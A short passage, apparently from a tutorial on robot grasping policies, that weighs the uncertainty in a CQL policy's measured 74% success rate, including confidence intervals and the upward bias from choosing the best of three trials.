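| Best cloned policy | 0.62 | 58 |

The CQL policy's true success rate is probably between 65% and 83%, so it very likely beats the existing controller's 60%. Its 13-point lead over the first policy is less certain, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 26 points. The measured 74% may also be slightly too high, because the team picked the highest of three noisy results. If all three policies were equally good, the highest result would exceed the true rate by nearly four points on average.

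The team cannot tell from the trials whether one of the 37 untested policies is better, or how well the chosen one will grasp objects unlike those in the test. They can deploy the CQL policy and keep counting its successes. These later grasps give an unbiased estimate of its success rate because the team did not use them to choose it.
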